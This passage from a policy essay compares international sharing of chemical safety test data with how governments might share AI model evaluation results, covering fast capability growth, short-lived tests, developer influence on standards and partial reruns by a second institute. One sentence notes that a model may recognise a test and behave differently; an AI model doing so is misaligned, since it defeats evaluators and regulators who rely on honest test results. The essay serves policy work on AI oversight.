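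Governments that accept each other's test data still make their own decisions. One country can ban a pesticide while another allows it, based on the same rat study. AI would need the same separation between data and decisions. The EU could accept an American score for a model's hacking ability and still apply its own risk definition and safety margin.

### Where the comparison fails

Chemicals don't change while scientists test them. At UK AISI's February estimate, the length of hacking task that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. Over the two years of a rat study it would grow about 34-fold:

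2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34

An AI test result can also become outdated even if no one trains a new model, because better elicitation can raise the score and a developer can alter a hosted model between the test and the sale. AI evaluators usually have no copy of the weights for later checks, whereas a laboratory can keep a sample of a chemical. Unlike a chemical, a model may also recognize a test and behave differently.

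AI test methods also go out of date quickly. A hacking test may be too easy for new models within a year, whereas OECD governments can spend years agreeing on a chemical test guideline and then use it for decades.

For AI, governments could still copy the slow-changing part of the chemical system by agreeing on lasting rules for testers about independence, logs, model versions, margins of error and secure storage, and inspecting testers against those rules. A smaller technical group could replace the test tasks every six months. Each result would apply to one exact version of a model and expire after six months or when the developer made a significant change, whichever came first. The US and the EU could begin with hacking tests, because computers can score many of them and both sides already treat hacking as a serious risk.

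### Who would write the standards

Developers know the most about frontier models and can afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings, so they could easily dominate the writing of standards. The EU code defines "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept. If the FRONTIER Act's "widely-accepted" methods came to mean much the same thing, companies could keep a demanding test out of the law by declining to adopt it.

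The EU has some protection against this. Independent experts led the drafting of its code, which often requires the "state of the art", defined as going beyond best practice. The Commission's research arm has also published six studies of methods and benchmarks that could shape enforcement, according to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*. Governments should go further by paying independent testers to sit on the committees. They should also give legal effect only to a version of the standard they have reviewed, so that a committee couldn't weaken the law by editing it.

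Countries are likely to settle for a weak test if they try to agree on how much danger is acceptable, but much less likely to do so if they agree only on how to measure it. Each government could keep its own threshold and ask for extra tests if it explained why the shared test missed a danger. Companies would complain about the extra work, but they still wouldn't have to repeat the shared test for each country.

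Losing independent second opinions would be a more serious drawback. A second team's results can expose a setup error, as happened in the Network's 2024 pilot. If nobody caught the error, it could affect decisions around the world.

Having a second institute rerun some of the tasks would reduce this danger, but the sample can't be too small. If a fault affects six of 100 tasks, a random sample of ten has only a 48% chance of including at least one of the six. With 30 tasks, the chance is 89%. An agreement on accepting results should therefore have another country's institute rerun about 30% of the tasks before it sees the first institute's scores. That would cost much less than a full second test, and governments could pay for it with part of what companies save.
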